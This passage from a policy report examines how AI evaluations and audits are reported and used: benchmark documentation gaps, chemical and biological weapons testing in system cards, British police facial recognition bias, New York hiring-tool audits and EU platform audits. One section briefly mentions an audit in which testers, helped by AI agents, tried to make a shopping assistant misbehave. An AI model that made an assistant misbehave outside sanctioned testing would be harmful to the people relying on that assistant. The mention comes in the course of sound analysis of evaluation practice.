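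Reuel and colleagues therefore built two views of the same data, a research mode for specialists and a summary mode for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers. Visitors see the summary mode first.

| Information | Research mode | Summary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | A list of the settings by name | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Scores that may not be comparable | The size of the gap and the settings that differ | A caveat in ordinary prose |
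| The scoring rule | Type of score, minimum and maximum, and any AI model used as a judge | One sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher" |

Summary mode also shows who reported a score and the risks associated with the benchmark. Each benchmark has a short note with headings for what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for.

Two interviewees praised the tool, one of them for the time it saved. The researchers have not yet systematically tested how usable it is or whether it changes officials' conclusions. The experiment with one-page cards about supermarket systems gives some reason to expect that a shorter format would help. But an official who reads the sentence about undocumented prompting learns only that the information is missing, not whether the prompting could have changed the score by half a point or by 14 points.

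Translation can also change the meaning. In the paper, *completeness* is the share of 28 documentation fields that someone has filled in for a benchmark. In its guide *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, matches this measure with the question "Were the relevant risk areas evaluated at all?" An official who had read the guide might therefore take a high completeness score as a sign that someone had checked for the main risks, even if the model had perfectly documented scores in mathematics and none on bias.

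The guide is otherwise careful to explain that a blank means "not reported" and should never count as a low score, and that the tool neither ranks models nor certifies them as safe. It also suggests wording that a policy reader can defend, such as "the collection contains no safety evaluations for this model", which allows for the possibility that the tests exist elsewhere.

### What a score means for a decision

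Officials often want to know, above all, whether a score is good enough for a given purpose. The Evaluation Cards tool leaves this out because the answer depends on the law and on how people will use the system.

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). All 19 used them to compare models, such as to see whether a new version beat the old one. A poor score could end a project, but a good one was seldom enough to approve a model for use. People in product and policy jobs often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. One person in policy said that informing policy requires knowing what a system can do in absolute terms, not only whether it does better than another. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week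 to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

Only three of the 19 worked in policy, and two of those were research scientists. Models and tests have also changed a great deal since. But the distinction between relative and absolute measures still applies, because a regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous learns little from hearing that it outperforms its predecessor.

One proposed remedy is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under it, a developer should say in advance what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and compare the model's score with that of human experts or explain why it has not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to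 the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one card. None of the cards met the other seven, which included stating what evidence would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong.

Three examples show how such omissions can mislead an official:

- **No human comparison.** Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not how worrying the level was. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and was roughly level on the others. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)
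- **An easier format.** OpenAI gave its models a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When the test's makers later required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result, and the test's makers had not yet published their recommended method.
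- **No sample question.** Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of an attack.

A model that can only recall facts may be no more dangerous than a library, so an official would need to know whether the questions tested more than recall.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. The kind of user matters because a regulator can learn little from a test built around typical users about what an expert with bad intentions could do.

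### When findings go out of date

Most of the 20 reports in the audit card study gave enough detail to identify roughly what the auditors had tested, but none specified what would make the findings obsolete. Staufer and colleagues suggest conditions such as training the model substantially further, changing other components of the system, or using it in a new setting. Readers can't reliably judge from the publication date whether the findings still apply, because a model may change within a week or stay the same for a year. Brundage and colleagues add that companies often update their systems without giving outside testers access to reassess them. Someone reading a report six months later may therefore be relying on tests of a version that is no longer in use.

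People who have to act on audit findings want to be able to repeat them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The practitioners looked at records of an audit in which testers, helped by AI agents, had tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, and said what they would need before acting on the findings. They wanted to know what the audit had covered and how the testers had produced each finding. They also wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair to check whether the repair had worked.

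They were just as interested in the AI agents that helped with the audit. An agent whose attack methods are a year old may miss current weaknesses. If the software that detects failures has changed, a fall in the failure rate may come from the new detector rather than a better product. An official comparing this year's audit with last year's would need to know the versions of both the model and the testing tools.

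The four also disagreed about which failures to look at first. One would escalate privacy and fairness failures however rare they were, and another put severity ahead of frequency. A third started with the most common failure and asked whether the model was at fault or the company had left out a filter. A summary that lists failures by frequency would therefore suit the third better than the first two.

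Four people from one industry cannot represent regulators, who do not repair products themselves. But a regulator that orders a repair has to check that the company made it, which requires much the same record of the original test.

### What fuller reports cost

Each extra item in a report takes time to complete. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that auditors often work with few resources and that the burden would be heaviest for small organisations and urgent evaluations. Filling in the form may leave less time for testing, or delay a report that an official needs before a vote. Reuel and colleagues note that manual reporting forms have seldom caught on. Their system therefore extracts most of its information automatically and accepts partial records, but it covers only information that has already been published.

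A standard reporting form could also lock in current practices too early. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, reports that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

Confidentiality also limits what reports can include. Publishing the questions from a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and could let developers train their models on the answers, which would ruin the test. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian position as a case for maximum transparency, balanced by "selective disclosure" that withholds such details. Reed and colleagues counted a withheld item as reported if the developer gave a security reason and a third party had vouched for the item. A single example question with the dangerous parts blacked out may be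 enough to show what a test is like.

A third party's word helps only if readers have reason to trust the third party, and to judge that they need the missing information about who selected and paid the testers. Security is also a weak reason for most of the gaps the audit card study found. Disclosing that testers had ten days, that the developer paid them, or that the findings apply until the next major update would not help anyone build a weapon, although companies may have commercial reasons to keep contract terms private.

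Fuller reports may also give false reassurance, because a bad test can be fully documented. In the audit card study, a report would have received full marks for the item on review if it included a statement that nobody had reviewed the work and an explanation why. The benchmark MMLU-Pro has 26 of its 28 documentation fields filled in, yet 98% of the results published for it lack a setting needed to rerun the test. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present good documentation as proof of a good evaluation. To discourage this, the researchers assign no grades or pass marks. But their site shows a badge with the percentage of a model's results that are fully documented, and a hurried reader could easily mistake 90% for a grade.

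Disclosures can also be false, and a checklist can't detect that. Staufer and colleagues point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, which depend on someone with the power to inspect the records.

Officials also need a way to respond when information is missing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that independent bodies checking AI systems be allowed to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot secure a pass by withholding information. This would give companies a reason to supply the missing information. The incentive works only where a company needs a pass, and publishing a voluntary system card doesn't require one.

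## What happened after tests found bias in British police facial recognition?

The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the software behind the Essex cameras, also tested the software that all British police forces use to search the Police National Database. Its report includes much of what officials need to judge a test, such as the number of people photographed, the error rates at five match thresholds and their uncertainty. Police chiefs learned of the main finding, that false matches mostly involved women and Black and Asian people, more than a year before the public did. They raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it again within weeks.

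### How the searches work

The database holds about 19 million *custody images*, the photographs that police take of people they detain. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, and the software returns the most similar faces. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from facial recognition on live cameras. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's report. A trained operator compares the pictures, an investigating officer checks them again, and police should find other evidence before they act on a match.

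Unlike a false match at a camera van, which affects a passer-by, a false match in the database can turn someone who was nowhere near the crime into a suspect because an old custody photograph of them resembles the face in the picture.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested the software in 2022, a year after an upgrade. The new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but it made more false matches for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups. In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned the laboratory to examine the problem independently. It was also working to greatly increase the number of searches and wanted the results to inform future spending, so this report, unlike many on AI, had readers who were waiting to use it in a decision.

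### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests with photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras. In 3,513 searches, the person's picture was among about 180,000 custody images, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the person's picture was not among the images, so any candidate the software returned was wrong, and only the threshold for a match could stop it from returning some.

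All the figures below are per 1,000 searches.

| Match threshold | Right person found, when in the database | At least one false candidate, when the person is absent | The same, for Black women | The same, for white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 716 | 149 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 385 | 32 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compare false positives between groups, the laboratory chose 0.80, because it wanted a threshold within the range that police use and at which the gaps were large enough to matter. Per 1,000 searches for a person who was not in the database, the number that returned at least one false candidate was:

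| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 30 | 53 | 40 |
| Black | 99 | 4 | 55 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

One search can return many candidates, so the number of people wrongly listed could be higher than these figures. Searches for women account for almost all of the overall rate for Black people, 55 per 1,000. Searches for people in their twenties gave 52 false results per 1,000, compared with one per 1,000 for people over 41.

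Wilding and Boffey write that at certain settings the software produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the ratio is unreliable. The false positive rate for white participants and its standard error are both 0.04%, as would happen if a single person out of 168 caused all the errors. A second such person could have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

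The laboratory also estimated each group's share of top false candidates if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. Black women account for about 1% of arrests in the six groups, but would make up 9% of these false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men account for 69% of arrests and would make up 29%. The estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have.

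A higher threshold reduces false matches but creates a smaller gap between ethnic groups in missed matches. At 0.90 the software returned no false candidates, but it missed 13% of the Black participants who were in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. A missed match can let a guilty person escape, and a false match can lead police to an innocent one.

### A limited set of circumstances

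The Home Office left these rates by group out of its summary. It wrote that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups in its search results, without naming the groups.

Some evidence supports the phrase. At a match threshold of 0.85, the differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant. Judging by arrests, police also seldom search for Black women, who had the highest error rate at the 0.80 threshold.

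But the Home Office was describing the threshold that police actually use, and its summary suggests that this is 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's threshold. In the laboratory's test, that rate was about 99% at 0.80 and above 99% at lower thresholds, but only 97.4% at 0.85. The Home Office and the police refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they were using. If it is 0.75, the laboratory's test would predict a false candidate in more than a third of searches for Black women who are not in the database, which would be hard to call limited.

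The rates in daily use could differ from all of these. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so chance resemblances are more likely. Security camera images are also often worse than the test photographs, and the laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores.

### Why the threshold went back down

Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal police documents, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents the heads of the forces, then ordered a higher threshold and reversed the order the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate dates both the order and its reversal to November 2024.

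Forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At the 2024 rate of about 250,000 searches a year, nearly 9,000 fewer searches a month would return a possible match. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change had greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but also recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

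The police may have lost many real leads. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 16 correct matches per 1,000, but the pictures there were mostly clear. If blurred pictures of the right person score lower, a higher threshold would discard many more of them. The fall from 56% to 14% would also occur if most of the lost candidates were false. To tell which it was, the police would have needed to know how many of the earlier candidates were the right person.

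The council could see the number of leads fall, but apparently had no good way to measure their value when it lowered the threshold. Two years later, inspectors reported that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from retrospective searches and often lacked the information to assess what the searches contributed to investigations.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raised the question of whether the technology was useful only to people who accepted its biases. Better software could have reduced this conflict between usefulness and bias. Cognitec, which made the algorithm, had released newer versions, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* shows that its false match rate for the worst-affected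 group fell sharply between 2018 and 2024. But the Home Office buys the software, so police chiefs could not upgrade it on their own.

The reversal seems to have had more to do with whom each setting hurt than with any doubt about the finding. The forces that complained noticed within weeks that they were losing leads, and their own council could restore the old, lower threshold. That threshold harmed people whose photographs were in the database, few of whom would ever learn that a search had returned their face. The data protection regulator might have argued for them, but it did not know about the test.

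### Publication in December 2025

In spring 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to make more use of retrospective searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. By then the police chiefs had known about the bias for several months, but the public had not.

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in early December 2025, together with its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the consultation included proposals to let police search passport and driving licence photographs. The government therefore disclosed the bias while asking for public support for wider use of facial recognition. It had already bought and tested a replacement algorithm, so it could also announce a remedy, which probably made the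 disclosure easier.

On 5 December, Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said her office had heard of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), she called this disappointing because the ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO had also been auditing forces' use of facial recognition since at least that June. Its auditors could examine a force's policies and records, but the Home Office held the most important evidence about the software.

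William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, suggested that the Home Office consider how to keep regulators informed of relevant research and known risks of bias. Police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee local forces, also criticised the delay. They said there was no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but that this seemed to be "more by luck than design".

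The Home Office replied that it had already acted, citing the new algorithm, reissued police training and guidance, updated equality assessments and a new inspection commissioned by the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, in November. None of these measures required forces to give up investigative leads.

### Does human review catch the errors?

The official defence of the old algorithm depends on people checking its results. The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and an investigator must both review every possible match, and that neither may treat it as evidence. If the checks work, a false match takes up some of an officer's time and the person in the photograph never hears about it. A lower threshold would then be a reasonable way to find more suspects.

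The laboratory tested only the software, not these checks, and put any correction of bias by human operators outside the scope of its study. It found that most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture. An officer reviewing a search for a Black woman will therefore probably have to distinguish her from other Black women whose faces the software rates as similar, which is harder than rejecting obvious mismatches.

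The best evidence so far comes from the inspection that His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services published in November 2026. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when police use them appropriately. The searches also reduce the need to circulate suspects' pictures through the media. But some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and acted inappropriately.

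The Home Office published a survey of 779 database users at the same time. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, although the Home Office had presented reissued training as part of its response to the bias. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Respondents were only 13% of eligible users and may not be typical, but they are among the people the safeguard depends on.

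Internal audits should detect such lapses, since each force must examine 1% of its search records. LBC gives the police chiefs' own figures for the 43 forces in England and Wales:

| What the force did | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Appointed an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Appointed no auditor | 7 |
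| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces could therefore show that they had done the check.

It is unknown whether the bias has led to a wrongful arrest. Police documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of one from database searches, but that is weak evidence if forces do not look for them. The inspectors later said they could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the current use of the technology, cites two wrongful cases, in which a man was held for nine hours and a roofer was taken to court. These cases show that facial recognition can lead police to the wrong person, but not that the differences between groups in the laboratory's test were responsible. Big Brother Watch accepts that there may be a place for retrospective searches if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and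 fingerprints. It objects to police continuing to use the present algorithm at settings they know to be biased.

### Audits by the data protection regulator

The ICO has powers over police use of personal data that the inspectorate lacks, but so far it has relied mostly on cooperation. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* (August 2026) summarises audits of South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester police, all carried out with the forces' consent. The auditors made 107 recommendations. Forces accepted 93 fully and 14 partly, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

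The auditors' recommendations got a much better reception than the higher threshold did, probably because following them was less of a burden. Many concerned senior oversight, training, records of what data forces hold, and how long they keep images. Complying with these takes staff time but does not reduce the number of suspects a search returns. The auditors also told forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. In March 2026, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called for routine bias testing by all forces. But individual forces do not choose the national algorithm, and the chiefs' council, not individual forces, changed the national threshold.

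Forces generally complied better when using live cameras than when running retrospective searches, even though live cameras attract more public controversy. Greater Manchester's assurance rating for retrospective searches was "limited" because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

The ICO raised its concerns about the bias with the Home Office and the police chiefs, who responded with training, oversight reporting, equality assessments and a plan to replace the algorithm. The ICO is monitoring cases in which incorrect matches harm people, and it reserves the right to take further action. It has therefore accepted, for now, that police may keep using the old algorithm with safeguards that inspectors later found to be uneven.

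The audit of the Metropolitan Police, the largest force, followed in November 2026. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the ICO made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three urgent and 11 high-priority, and 11 on live cameras, none urgent. The force's data protection officer appeared detached from the oversight of retrospective searches, and the force did not list the national database separately in its register of information. Staff said they searched that database only after the force's own system had failed to find a match, but this process was poorly documented. The ICO still gave the force an overall rating of "reasonable" for both technologies, so the ratings alone don't show the difference between them.

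### The replacement and the planned law

The replacement comes from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs as the old software (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the new algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no one when the person was absent, so there were no differences between groups.

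A perfect score on 401 people is limited evidence, partly because the sample included only 60 Black women. By the rule of three, no false matches among 60 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. But the algorithm made no errors across a wide range of thresholds, which is reassuring, and it also did fairly well outside that range. When the testers lowered the threshold until 5% of searches for absent people returned a false candidate, the only statistically significant gaps were between age groups.

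Police were not yet using the new algorithm nationally in late 2026. The Home Office had promised operational tests early in the year, but in November the inspectors recommended that the department establish the new national facial recognition system by December 2027. If the change takes that long, police will have used the old algorithm for more than three years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

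Someone will also have to choose the new threshold. If poor pictures of real suspects score below 3,052, forces will again lose leads and have the same reason as in 2024 to ask for a lower setting. The test gives the safe range for searching 180,000 custody images with clear photographs, but it cannot show whether forces will keep to that range when they search 19 million images with doorbell footage.

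New legislation could settle who makes that choice. The government plans to regulate police facial recognition in a Police Reform Bill, and its 2025 consultation proposed a new oversight body that would absorb the roles of the biometrics commissioner and the forensic science regulator, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The inspectors want a statutory code of practice for retrospective searches and independent oversight of all police facial recognition. The ICO wants data protection law to remain the foundation of any new system. When the next report of this kind arrives, it will matter most whether the new body receives the test results at the same time as the police and whether it can stop the police from lowering a threshold.

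## What happens to the audits that laws require?

The public learned about the bias in British police software more than a year after police chiefs did, because the Home Office could choose when to publish the test. Some laws remove that choice by requiring organisations to commission audits and publish the results. Since 2023, New York City has required this of employers that use hiring software. The European Union requires it of the largest online platforms. The best evidence on whether compulsory audits work comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, where researchers and the regulator changed the audit rules for some plants and not for others.

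### The impact ratio

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, which covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such software only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result.

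The audits report an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For example, if an employer uses a tool to decide which applicants to interview, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects for an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
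| White women | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 400 | 108 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 400 | 88 | 22% | 0.73 |

The 0.73 is 22% divided by 30%. Comparing only women with men would give a ratio of 0.90, and comparing only Black with white applicants would give 0.84. Neither figure shows how badly Black women do, so the city also requires auditors to compare combinations of race and sex.

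American regulators and courts often use a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that deserves investigation. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.73 has complied and can keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, the law relies on publicity to let applicants avoid biased tools, which should push employers and vendors towards fairer ones.

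The ratio can also hide large differences. If a tool lets through 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio is 0.83, which looks acceptable, but the tool rejects women two and a half times as often as men. For tools that give scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, so an employer that interviews only the top 5% could publish a ratio close to 1 even if almost everyone in that 5% were a man.

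Auditors and employers have a lot of freedom in how they produce these numbers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems with the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups, among others. They work for a company that sells software for these audits, so they are criticising rules that bring it business.

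### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

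The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't see how they make hiring decisions. A missing audit could mean that an employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or has decided to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

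Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the share could be different for warehouses or shops. But later counts were also low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that about 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024 and that the city had taken no enforcement action. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

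The published results look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry, who said that many of the hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for a legally required audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the Cornell study had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

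These interviews also show that auditors could calculate a ratio but could not make the client publish it. Most employers rent their tools from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's software and training data. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.73 may therefore be unable to say what causes it.

Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.73 would help the plaintiff. Wright and colleagues think some lawyers may advise employers that breaking the publication rule is the smaller risk. Their data fit this explanation but can't prove it.

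Small groups are often missing from the reports for a different reason. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the published audits omitted 20% of their ratios on this ground. The exemption has a good statistical justification. If 50 Native American applicants had also applied to the invented employer, the ratio would be 0.80 if the tool selected 12 of them and 0.73 if it selected 11, so one person would determine whether the ratio fell below 0.80. But most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups, and the law gives these groups little protection if nobody ever reports on them. Pooling several years of data could give a usable ratio.

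The reports were also of little use to job seekers. Students often ran out of time before finding them, and no report explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Auditors don't have to say that a lower ratio means a worse result for the group.

The law seems to have had some effect anyway. Columbia News Service reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether applicants are better off, because the law doesn't require audits of the human recruiters who replace the tools.

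### An audit of the enforcers

DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find employers that break the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits public bodies, published an assessment of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

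*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives the Comptroller's counts:

| What the Comptroller looked at | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that DCWP had reviewed | 32 |
| Problems that DCWP found | 1 |
| Problems that the Comptroller's auditors found | At least 17 |
| Complaints that DCWP received | 2 |
| Test calls that reached the right place | 3 of 12 |

Two complaints in two years are almost no evidence of how many employers complied, because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and most of those who called would apparently have reached the wrong office. The 17 problems reflect worse on DCWP, because it had already examined those companies without needing a tip and had evidently missed things that another public body could find.

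DCWP responded to this audit by committing to adopt most of its recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller was in a very different position from a hiring-tool auditor, since DCWP had not chosen the Comptroller, did not pay for the work and could not keep the result private.

The city's other step since then has been to require a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). DLA Piper expected the criticism to bring stricter enforcement, and in August 2026 Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still presenting the Comptroller's audit as a sign of where regulation was heading. These are predictions by people who advise employers, and they don't show that DCWP has begun to catch more violations.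 Repeating the 32-company comparison would show whether it has.

Cunningham and Witt also describe a different approach in Illinois. Since January 2026, the state's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use AI in those decisions. Discrimination itself therefore violates the Illinois law, whereas employers violate Local Law 144 only by failing to audit, publish or notify.

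### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online services on matters such as illegal content, advertising and recommendation algorithms. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit of their compliance every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the act bars the auditor from selling the platform other services on the same matters in the year before or after the audit, auditing it for more than ten years in a row, or accepting a fee that depends on the result.

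Unlike New York's audits, these must include a verdict. The legal text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the auditor's opinion to be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Auditors who could not examine something must explain why.

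The platform must then adopt an *audit implementation report*, within a month of receiving the recommendations, that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify this and describe any alternative steps it has taken. It must also send the audit to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publish it within three months, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains. Officials can therefore see the problem, the suggested remedy and the company's answer together, which few of the reports in earlier sections offer.

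The weak point of these audits is the standard, because platforms usually decide how to measure their own compliance. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, says that platforms must handle notices of illegal content in a "timely" manner, and the platform usually turns that into a number. According to the audit report that X (2025), formerly Twitter, published, the company is responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing the benchmarks. Suppose a platform decides that "timely" means answering 90% of notices within seven days. If it answers 92% in that time, the auditor will find that it met its benchmark, even if illegal posts do most of their damage on the first day.

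An auditor who thinks seven days is too slow can say so in the comments. But according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final rules removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for the company's, in line with what many platforms and audit firms had requested. Deloitte is itself an audit firm, but the change has a reasonable basis, because two auditors with their own ideas of "timely" could reach opposite verdicts on the same platform. A benchmark set by the Commission would avoid both inconsistent verdicts and lenient criteria chosen by companies.

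The published benchmarks still have some value because they show what each company thinks the law requires of it, and a regulator can dispute that directly. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), DSA Observatory's critical review of the reports that 19 companies published at the end of 2024, counts the benchmarks among the few useful disclosures.

### Has the Commission used the audits?

The European Commission (2023) describes independent audits as an important tool for supervising the largest platforms. In explaining its rules for these audits, it said the reports should be "a valuable source of information" for itself and national regulators. There is little public evidence that the reports have played much part in a case.

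In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine on a very large platform under the act. The decision concerned the design of X's blue checkmarks, its advertisement repository and researchers' access to its data. Audits cannot have prompted the case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. Audits might have supplied supporting evidence later, but outsiders normally could not tell. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission presumes the evidence in its files to be confidential. The X decision became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

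The case against the Chinese online marketplace Temu also went ahead without a published audit. Kroet and Armangau (2025), in *EU Commission finds Temu in breach of online platform rules*, report that the Commission opened its investigation in October 2024 and reached a preliminary finding in July 2025 that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. Its evidence included a mystery-shopping exercise, which let it check for unsafe goods without waiting for an audit. KPMG (2026) compared the audit reports of different platforms and noted that Temu had not published one by December 2025.

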